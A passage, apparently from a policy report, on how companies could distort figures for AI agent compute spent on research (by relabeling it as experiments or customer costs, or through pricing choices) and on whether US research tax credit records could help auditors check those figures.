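| Values agent inference at its list price of $100 million, which also raises the total | 22.7% | 37.4% |

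Relabeling spending on agents as spending on experiments is the hardest distortion to catch, because total research spending stays the same. For example, a company might save its agents' sessions for later training and record the original inference as synthetic data generation. Only a check of individual sessions would reveal this.

Moving costs between research and customers also changes the gross margin. A company that records its research agents' compute as a cost of serving customers makes its product look less profitable, which discourages hiding the agents this way. Recording customers' inference as research makes the product look more profitable, so a company preparing to sell shares could be tempted to do it even if it didn't care about automation figures. The added research spending would look to an analyst like larger experiments.

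A company has more discretion over prices, because it chooses the rates, discounts and stand-in models used to calculate its list-price value. It should therefore name its price list, keep using the same one and publish the cost figure beside the list-price value. If it changes any rule, it should also recalculate earlier quarters.

### Whether tax records could serve

Companies that claim the US research tax credit already keep some of the necessary records. Section 41 of the tax code lets them count wages for research, supplies, payments to use computers in research, and generally 65% of what they pay outside contractors for research. Wages and rented computing are separate categories, and both exclude work for customers. Chan and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions of research could also make companies easier to compare.

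The computing category leaves out chips the company owns, because the credit doesn't cover depreciation. Suppose the invented company rents 40% of its research compute and owns the rest. Its tax records would show about $163 million of computing instead of $408 million, and the staff share calculated from those records would be 42% instead of 22.7%. If it then bought all its chips, the share would rise to 100% with no change in the research.

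The wage category also differs from the accounts. It is based on taxable pay, so share awards count when employees owe tax on them, which may be years after the company granted them. When at least 80% of an employee's work qualifies, the company can count all of that person's wages. Research done outside the United States doesn't qualify.

Tax returns are confidential, so these records would help an auditor more than the public. The auditor could use them to check which employees the company treats as researchers and which cloud bills it assigns to research. A rented chip falls into the same tax category whether it runs an agent or an experiment, so the auditor would still need the job tags to know which it ran.
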